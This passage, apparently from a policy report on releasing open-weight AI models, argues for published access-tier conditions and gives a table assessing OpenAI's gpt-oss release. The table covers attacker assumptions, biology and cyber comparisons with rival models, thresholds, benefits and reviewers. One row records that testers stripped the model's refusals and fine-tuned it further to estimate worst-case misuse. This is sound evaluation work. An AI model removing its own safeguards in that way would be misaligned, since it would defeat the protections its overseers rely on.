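Access tiers seem most useful for a model clearly ahead of the best open-weight one, because the delay gives defenders more time. They achieve little if an equally capable model is already public. A developer that uses tiers should publish the conditions for moving to the next tier and a date for reviewing the decision, so that a temporary restriction does not become permanent by default.

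### A judgement form, filled in for gpt-oss

| Question | Answer for gpt-oss in August 2025 | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| What is the release? | Two models with downloadable weights; OpenAI ran the main risk tests on the larger one | Clear |
| Who is the attacker? | A skilled team with millions of dollars for computing that cannot train such a model from scratch | Clear, but leaves out better-resourced groups that might publish a retrained version |
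| Did testers modify the model as an attacker could? | Yes; they removed refusals and trained it further in biology and cyber security | Good, though the training data were limited and the scaffolds simple |
| What could attackers already download? | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking | Good for biology; no open-weight comparison for cyber attacks |
| What does the release add in biology? | Probably a little; the modified model was level with or slightly ahead of its rivals on most tests | Fairly good, and probably overstated because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals |
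| What does it add in cyber attacks? | Unknown, but its absolute ability was low; it failed every simulated network without hints | Fair |
| Is it below an absolute danger threshold? | OpenAI said yes, because the model was generally weaker than o3 | Weak in biology, because o3 was near the line and the thresholds are unpublished |
| Is it easier to use than existing models? | Yes; it runs on much cheaper hardware | Known, but not part of the risk comparison |
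| How far has the baseline risen in the past year? | OpenAI did not report this | Missing |
| What are the benefits? | Private and cheap use, research on the weights, and possible gains in health care | Plausible, but not weighed against the risks in figures |
| What if the judgement is wrong? | OpenAI cannot recall the weights | Certain |
| Does the release shorten defenders' preparation time? | Probably not by much, since similar models were already public or came out within weeks | Fair for biology, weak for cyber attacks |
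| Who checked the work? | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | Useful on method; METR did not judge the release itself, and no reviewer could block it |
| **Judgement** | **Release was reasonable.** The small addition in biology and the low scores in cyber attacks both support it | Moderate confidence; a much more capable model would need a published threshold and a measure of the cumulative rise |
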